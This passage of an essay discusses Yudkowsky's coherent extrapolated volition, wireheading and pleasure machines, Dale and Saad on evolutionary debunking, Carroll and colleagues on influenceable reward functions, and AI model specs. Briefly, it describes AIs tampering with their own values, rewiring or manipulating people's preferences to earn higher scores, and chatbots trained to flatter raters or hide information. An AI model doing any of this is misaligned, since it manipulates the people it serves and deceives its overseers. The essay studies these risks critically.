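Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) goes much further. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so although Fred decides to take A, his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have B. To work out Fred's volition on harder questions, an AI would need a detailed model of his mind and a procedure for improving the model. Yudkowsky describes the procedure in a series of phrases, each with a different function.

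"Knew more" adds facts, such as where the diamond is. "Thought faster" adds time and skill. If another week of thought would lead you to a simpler plan, CEV uses that plan. "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If the AI weakens the hatred in its model of Fred, the modeled Fred is horrified by the plan, so CEV leaves it out. "Had grown up farther together" lets the modeled people influence one another, because nobody forms values alone.

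CEV also applies to itself. Before counting one of Fred's desires, the AI checks whether Fred would want that desire to count. If people would prefer some other procedure on reflection, CEV can rewrite itself or be replaced by that procedure.

Nothing in this list favors pleasure or rules it out. Someone ashamed of their cravings might wish to be a person who would refuse the machine, and someone worn out by ambition might wish to be a person who could simply enjoy it. Yudkowsky's phrases also leave unclear whether "knew more" includes having felt the bliss. CEV therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two advisors of Ruth, the hypothetical translator, one of whom tried the machine while the other only read about it.

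CEV does exclude one route to wireheading. Arbital objects to having an AI simply predict what civilization will want in a thousand years and do that, because by then everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains." CEV is supposed to ignore approval that results from such an accident and count only the changes that come from learning facts, considering arguments and understanding oneself.

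The result also depends on whose wishes the AI extrapolates. CEV uses everyone now alive. Arbital argues against adding other mammals, partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and partly because people's own wishes will protect animals if people would care about them on reflection. This choice could matter a great deal for wireheading, because other mammals vastly outnumber people. If most of them turned out to want only to feel good, hedonism might win with hardly any human support.

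### When extrapolated wishes disagree

Yudkowsky names three ways extrapolated wishes can fail to give clear instructions. "Spread" means the extrapolation could produce different results, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means your wishes conflict, so that you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a short-distance wish once someone explained it, but you would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible.

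Wishes also have to agree across people, and CEV weighs their strength and clarity as well as the number of people who hold them. A firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

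Suppose a system following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) had to decide whether to connect people to pleasure machines. If it predicted an 80% chance that people would end up as hedonists, for reasons nobody today could follow, it should keep the machines possible without connecting anyone. If 90% of people would clearly become hedonists and want everyone connected, a determined 10% might still be able to block the plan, though the majority could presumably connect themselves. If only 10% would become hedonists, they couldn't connect anyone else, but the others might not mind what they did with their own lives. Arbital compares such matters to pizza toppings. If people coherently want to survive but disagree about toppings, the AI should keep them alive and let them choose their own.

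Arbital's pizza example also suggests how much weight pleasure should have for one person. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. According to Arbital, one reasonable way to help them is to offer the slice they would enjoy most. But it isn't helpful to give a vegetarian pepperoni, even if they would enjoy the taste most. Pleasure can decide the choice when preferences are circular, without overriding a settled objection. By the same reasoning, the system might recommend the machine to someone whose preferences about it were circular, but not to someone who had thought about it and refused.

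These protections for minorities are weaker than they look. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky says that if CEV always required compromise, people would have to compromise even about whether to stop compromising, so he thinks a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the rules. Counting the strength of wishes can also work in the hedonists' favor. It protects animals in Arbital's example because hardly anyone would care much about continuing to hurt them, but someone who thinks that every galaxy without hedonium wastes an enormous amount of value would care very much about creating it.

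Arbital proposes a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates only the project's contributors to check whether they would find the result tolerable. If they wouldn't, it tries again without the parts of people's thinking that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power, and repeats the check. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down. Removing those parts wouldn't exclude hedonists who sincerely want everyone to be as happy as possible, because they care about others' welfare but disagree with them about what it is, so only the contributors could still block the outcome these hedonists want.

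### Whether our horror is evidence

Suppose CEV's answer is that everyone should live in permanent bliss, and people today are appalled. Muehlhauser and Helm treat dislike of such worlds as evidence that we value things besides bliss. But Yudkowsky thinks even a very good future is certain to contain something that horrifies us. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted whether to abolish slavery if it led to this.

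So shock by itself is weak evidence that the procedure has failed, but horror that lasts after people have heard the reasons for the plan can be much stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the extrapolation has malfunctioned, and that people would be shocked by every bad result and by 90% of good ones. Their shock then raises the chance of a malfunction only to about 22%. Now suppose that, after months of hearing the reasons, they would still be horrified by 80% of bad results but only 10% of good ones. Their lasting horror would raise the chance of a malfunction from 20% to about 67%.

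An AI's conclusion that people would endorse permanent bliss deserves more suspicion than other shocking conclusions, because several kinds of malfunction would produce it. If the modeled people had altered their own reward systems during reflection, they would all praise the result. An AI that had confused pleasure with value would reach the same conclusion. Even a convinced hedonist should want to check how the AI reached it.

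Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person, review the planned outcome and answer only yes or no. The limit is meant to keep the judge or the programmers from adjusting the future until it suits them. He would allow perhaps three attempts, since programmers who kept rejecting answers would eventually get the one they wanted. Arbital adds that looking at the outcome tempts people to override it, but refusing to look could let a simple programming error destroy the world.

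A single judge would bring present-day biases to the decision, including attachment to the life they know. Several judges with different backgrounds would reduce the effect of individual quirks, but not of a bias that nearly everyone shares. I would still be reluctant to remove the check, because a mistaken "yes", unlike a mistaken "no", may not leave time to try again.

### Debunking arguments inside an AI

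*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what could happen if an AI corrected people's values by looking at where those values came from. Dale and Saad compare evolutionary debunking arguments to discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to these arguments, learning that natural selection shaped our values undermines our reasons for holding them in the same way.

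Designers can't avoid these arguments by telling an AI to satisfy human preferences. People may want their values to respond to the best evidence, and that evidence may include how the values evolved. If an AI accepted the hedonist's claim that evolution discredits our love of knowledge and friendship but not our love of pleasure, it might conclude that people would prefer bliss on reflection.

Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't work either. Dale and Saad expect a highly capable AI to reconstruct them from other things it knows, or to notice the gap and suspect that the missing arguments were good. An AI that first encountered the arguments after its release might then abandon the values it had shown in training. But training the AI to accept some of the arguments is also risky. If it learns to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, it might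 also reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

They also describe "value tampering", in which an AI seeks out the arguments most likely to give it values that are easier to satisfy. Wireheading is the extreme case. Everitt and Hutter's chess player similarly arranged its own evidence to support an easier goal, but this AI would do it by choosing what to read.

Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err toward changing its values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes as long as none is fatal.

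A hedonist could object that the suffering that continues during the delay can't be undone either. This is a good objection to delaying pain relief, but almost every moral theory supports relieving pain anyway. It is a much weaker objection to delaying hedonium, because if civilization could last a billion years, studying the question for a thousand years would use up one millionth of that time.

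Dale and Saad suggest building in this caution by giving power to a parliament of AIs that think differently, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In their toy example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a defender of duties and rights, and a believer in common-sense morality. Researchers give them invented evidence that evolution explains away our belief that early death is bad, then ask whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget. One vote against is enough to block the killing. The scheme depends on the members making different mistakes, and copies of one model might share more errors than their assigned roles suggest. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it also suits only decisions that can wait.

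### Preferences that the system can change

A system that tries to satisfy people can succeed by changing what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that an AI told to satisfy human desires might do best by rewiring everyone to want nothing more than to lie quietly on the ground. Their desires would then never conflict, and the AI would need few resources to satisfy them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. The usual model of a decision scores every outcome with one fixed function. In the paper's model, the scoring function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In one example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before he is converted, Bob gives his first exposure to conspiracy theories a score of −100. Afterward, he gives each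 further exposure +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total from converting him is positive by the third step.

The same calculation works for Ruth. Suppose she now scores a year in the pleasure machine at 30 and a year of her ordinary life at 58, the same scores her advisor gave after only reading about the machine. After a year in the machine, she would score a year there at 80. The table compares ten years of each, assuming that the scores of Ruth's different selves are on the same scale.

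| Whose scores the AI uses | Machine | Ordinary life | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's at the start | 10 × 30 = 300 | 580 | Leaves her alone |
| Ruth's at the time, year by year | 30 + 9 × 80 = 750 | 580 | Connects her |
| Ruth's at the end | 10 × 80 = 800 | 580 | Connects her |

People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to use the scores Ruth gives at the end. But using those scores gives the AI the strongest incentive to change her, because none of her earlier objections would count.

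Using only her scores at the start can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he was miserable. Using only starting scores would also prevent people from outgrowing bad values.

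Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find serious faults in all of them. They class CEV among those that judge everything from one privileged point of view. That works if the designers pick the right point of view, but Ruth's advisors disagree about which one is right.

One proposal is that an AI may influence people only if every version of them that could result would think the outcome at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. The present Ruth would veto the machine, so the AI would leave her alone. The rule is sensible for an AI that might otherwise manipulate people, but it often permits no influence at all. It also favors the status quo. If Ruth were already connected to the machine, the version of her who loved it could veto any attempt to disconnect her.

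### Approval that wireheading produces

A narrower rule would let people change but give the AI no credit for approval that the machine produced. If the same current could have made Ruth praise bricks, her praise of the machine shouldn't count in the machine's favor. The AI could still learn from what she reported, such as how intense the pleasure was or whether it faded.

CEV can include this rule, because it asks which desires people would want it to count. Ruth could say now that she doesn't want a craving created by the machine to count. But a member of a strict sect could exclude all their future doubts in the same way.

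The rule would also discard too much if it applied to every influence. If Silverstein is right, Ruth learned to love reality because ordinary life rewarded honesty and punished deception. A system that ignored every attitude with that kind of history would have little left to learn from. The rule is easier to defend if it covers only changes that the AI causes. Ruth's upbringing then counts as part of who she is, and the AI gains nothing by altering her.

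Even then, the rule needs an exception for changes that people ask for. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Someone who signs up for music lessons may hope to love music they now find dull, and it would be perverse to ignore their enjoyment afterwards. Ruth could likewise agree in advance to let a month in the machine change her mind. Her consent would distinguish her case from manipulation, though it wouldn't prove that her new opinion was right.

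### Acting before anyone knows the answer

An AI can help people without first settling whether hedonism is true. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and leave most of the future for them to decide. Relieving agony, curing diseases and developing safer treatments for depression would fit that description, but converting existing people into hedonium would not, because nobody could reverse it.

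An obvious way to handle machines for one person is to let people choose whether to enter and give them a right to leave. Nozick's 1974 offer included such an exit every two years. But a right to leave doesn't much help someone who can't bring themselves to use it. Portenoy's patient pleaded for limits on her stimulator, then soon demanded it back. It would be better for Ruth to set the terms before she entered. She might spend a month in the machine and six months outside it, and only then decide whether to return. Nobody knows whether six months is long enough for a craving to fade, but she could still change her mind in either direction.

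Some people, such as infants, can't make this choice. Yudkowsky worries about extrapolating infants one at a time, because a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become a human adult. A baby in a pleasure machine might never form a wish to leave, so its contentment couldn't count as consent. This is one reason he would start with humanity's shared wishes. A system that started there could later grant everyone full individual choice, whereas one that began with purely individual choice would have no way to introduce shared rules afterwards.

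Letting people choose for themselves also doesn't settle what to do with the rest of the universe. Ruth can enter or leave a machine without deciding anyone else's future, but filling a galaxy with hedonium would leave no room there for cities.

### Credences, stakes and shares

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that reflection will lead everyone to the same view of the best future. People agree about health and wealth today partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With far more advanced technology, a life designed for maximum pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and someone who thinks a good life means satisfying preferences would want something very different. Similarly, two people who walk ten meters from the same spot end up close together, but after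 a hundred miles they may be far apart. Even two people who became hedonistic utilitarians might disagree about which experiences were best.

An AI could respond to such uncertainty by giving each theory a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. Suppose it gives 10% to hedonism and 90% to pluralism, the view that many things besides pleasure are good. Under pluralism, a galaxy of flourishing civilizations is worth 1 and a galaxy of hedonium is worth 0. Under hedonism, the civilizations are also worth 1, but the hedonium is worth 1,000 because it produces so much more pleasure.

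Dale and Saad discuss two ways to use such credences. One, "My Favorite Theory", is to follow the most likely theory, so the AI would choose civilizations. The other is to maximize expected value across theories. A galaxy of hedonium is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, while a galaxy of civilizations is worth 1, so the AI would choose hedonium. It would do the same at any credence above 0.1%, so a theory with very low credence can determine the decision if the value it assigns to an option is high enough.

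That result depends on treating one unit of value in hedonism as equal to one unit in pluralism, and philosophers have no agreed way to compare them. If the AI keeps the same credences but scores each theory's best outcome as 1, hedonium is worth 0.1 and civilizations about 0.9, so it chooses civilizations. It would be reckless to convert the universe into hedonium based on a comparison that nobody can justify.

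Dividing the resources avoids some of this difficulty. The AI could devote a share to each theory equal to its credence in that theory, or give each group of people a share and let them trade. Forethought describes a bargain in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and utilitarians get all other reachable galaxies. Both sides might accept if, for example, people with common-sense values get 95% of what they value from what happens in the Milky Way, where everyone now lives.

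| Rule | Hedonism gets, out of its best possible outcome | Pluralism gets, out of its best possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier theory | 0.1% | 100% |
| Maximize expected value on the raw scale | 100% | 0% |
| Split every galaxy 10% to 90% | About 10% | 90% |
| Civilizations in the Milky Way, hedonium elsewhere | Almost 100% | 95% |

The bargain is better than an even split by both theories' standards, because the hedonist wants as many galaxies as possible and doesn't care which ones, while this pluralist cares mostly about one. A pluralist who valued every galaxy equally would lose almost everything by accepting. Anyone who thought hedonium was horrible, rather than just a waste, might give up a great deal to prevent it.

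The starting point for bargaining also matters. In the version of Bostrom's parliament that Arbital discusses, a lottery makes one member dictator if the members fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rewards people who want to do harm. Suppose 1% of members would create a hell that the others rate at −100, while any other winner would create a future they rate at +1. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others, slightly less than nothing, so the 1% could demand the whole future in return for not creating hell. Arbital accepts this as a sufficient reason not to start from such a lottery. A fairer starting point might guarantee every existing person, including those who never want to use a pleasure machine, a good life that nobody could bargain away.

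### What AI companies do now

No company is trying to build CEV into the systems it sells. Arbital itself says CEV is far too difficult a goal for a first advanced AI, which should have a much more limited task. Companies instead publish rules for how their models should behave. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior.

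On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and lists the other four as harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. A model following this guidance shouldn't treat its prediction that an idealized Ruth would approve as a reason to connect her to a machine.

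This is close to Yudkowsky's own advice for everyday life. He thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that answer, because people are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.

Following instructions suits an assistant that mainly affects the person using it. Dale and Saad make the same distinction and add that a system able to shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on one person's whims. Instructions are also subject to the framing effects that make present choices unreliable, though people can usually take back a bad instruction soon after giving it.

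Written rules don't remove the incentives that training creates, either. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles using Ruth's scores at the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Without precautions, this can reward chatbots for flattering raters or hiding information from them. Training a recommendation system to maximize clicks over time resembles using Ruth's scores year by year, so the system can get more clicks by turning users into people who are easier to please.
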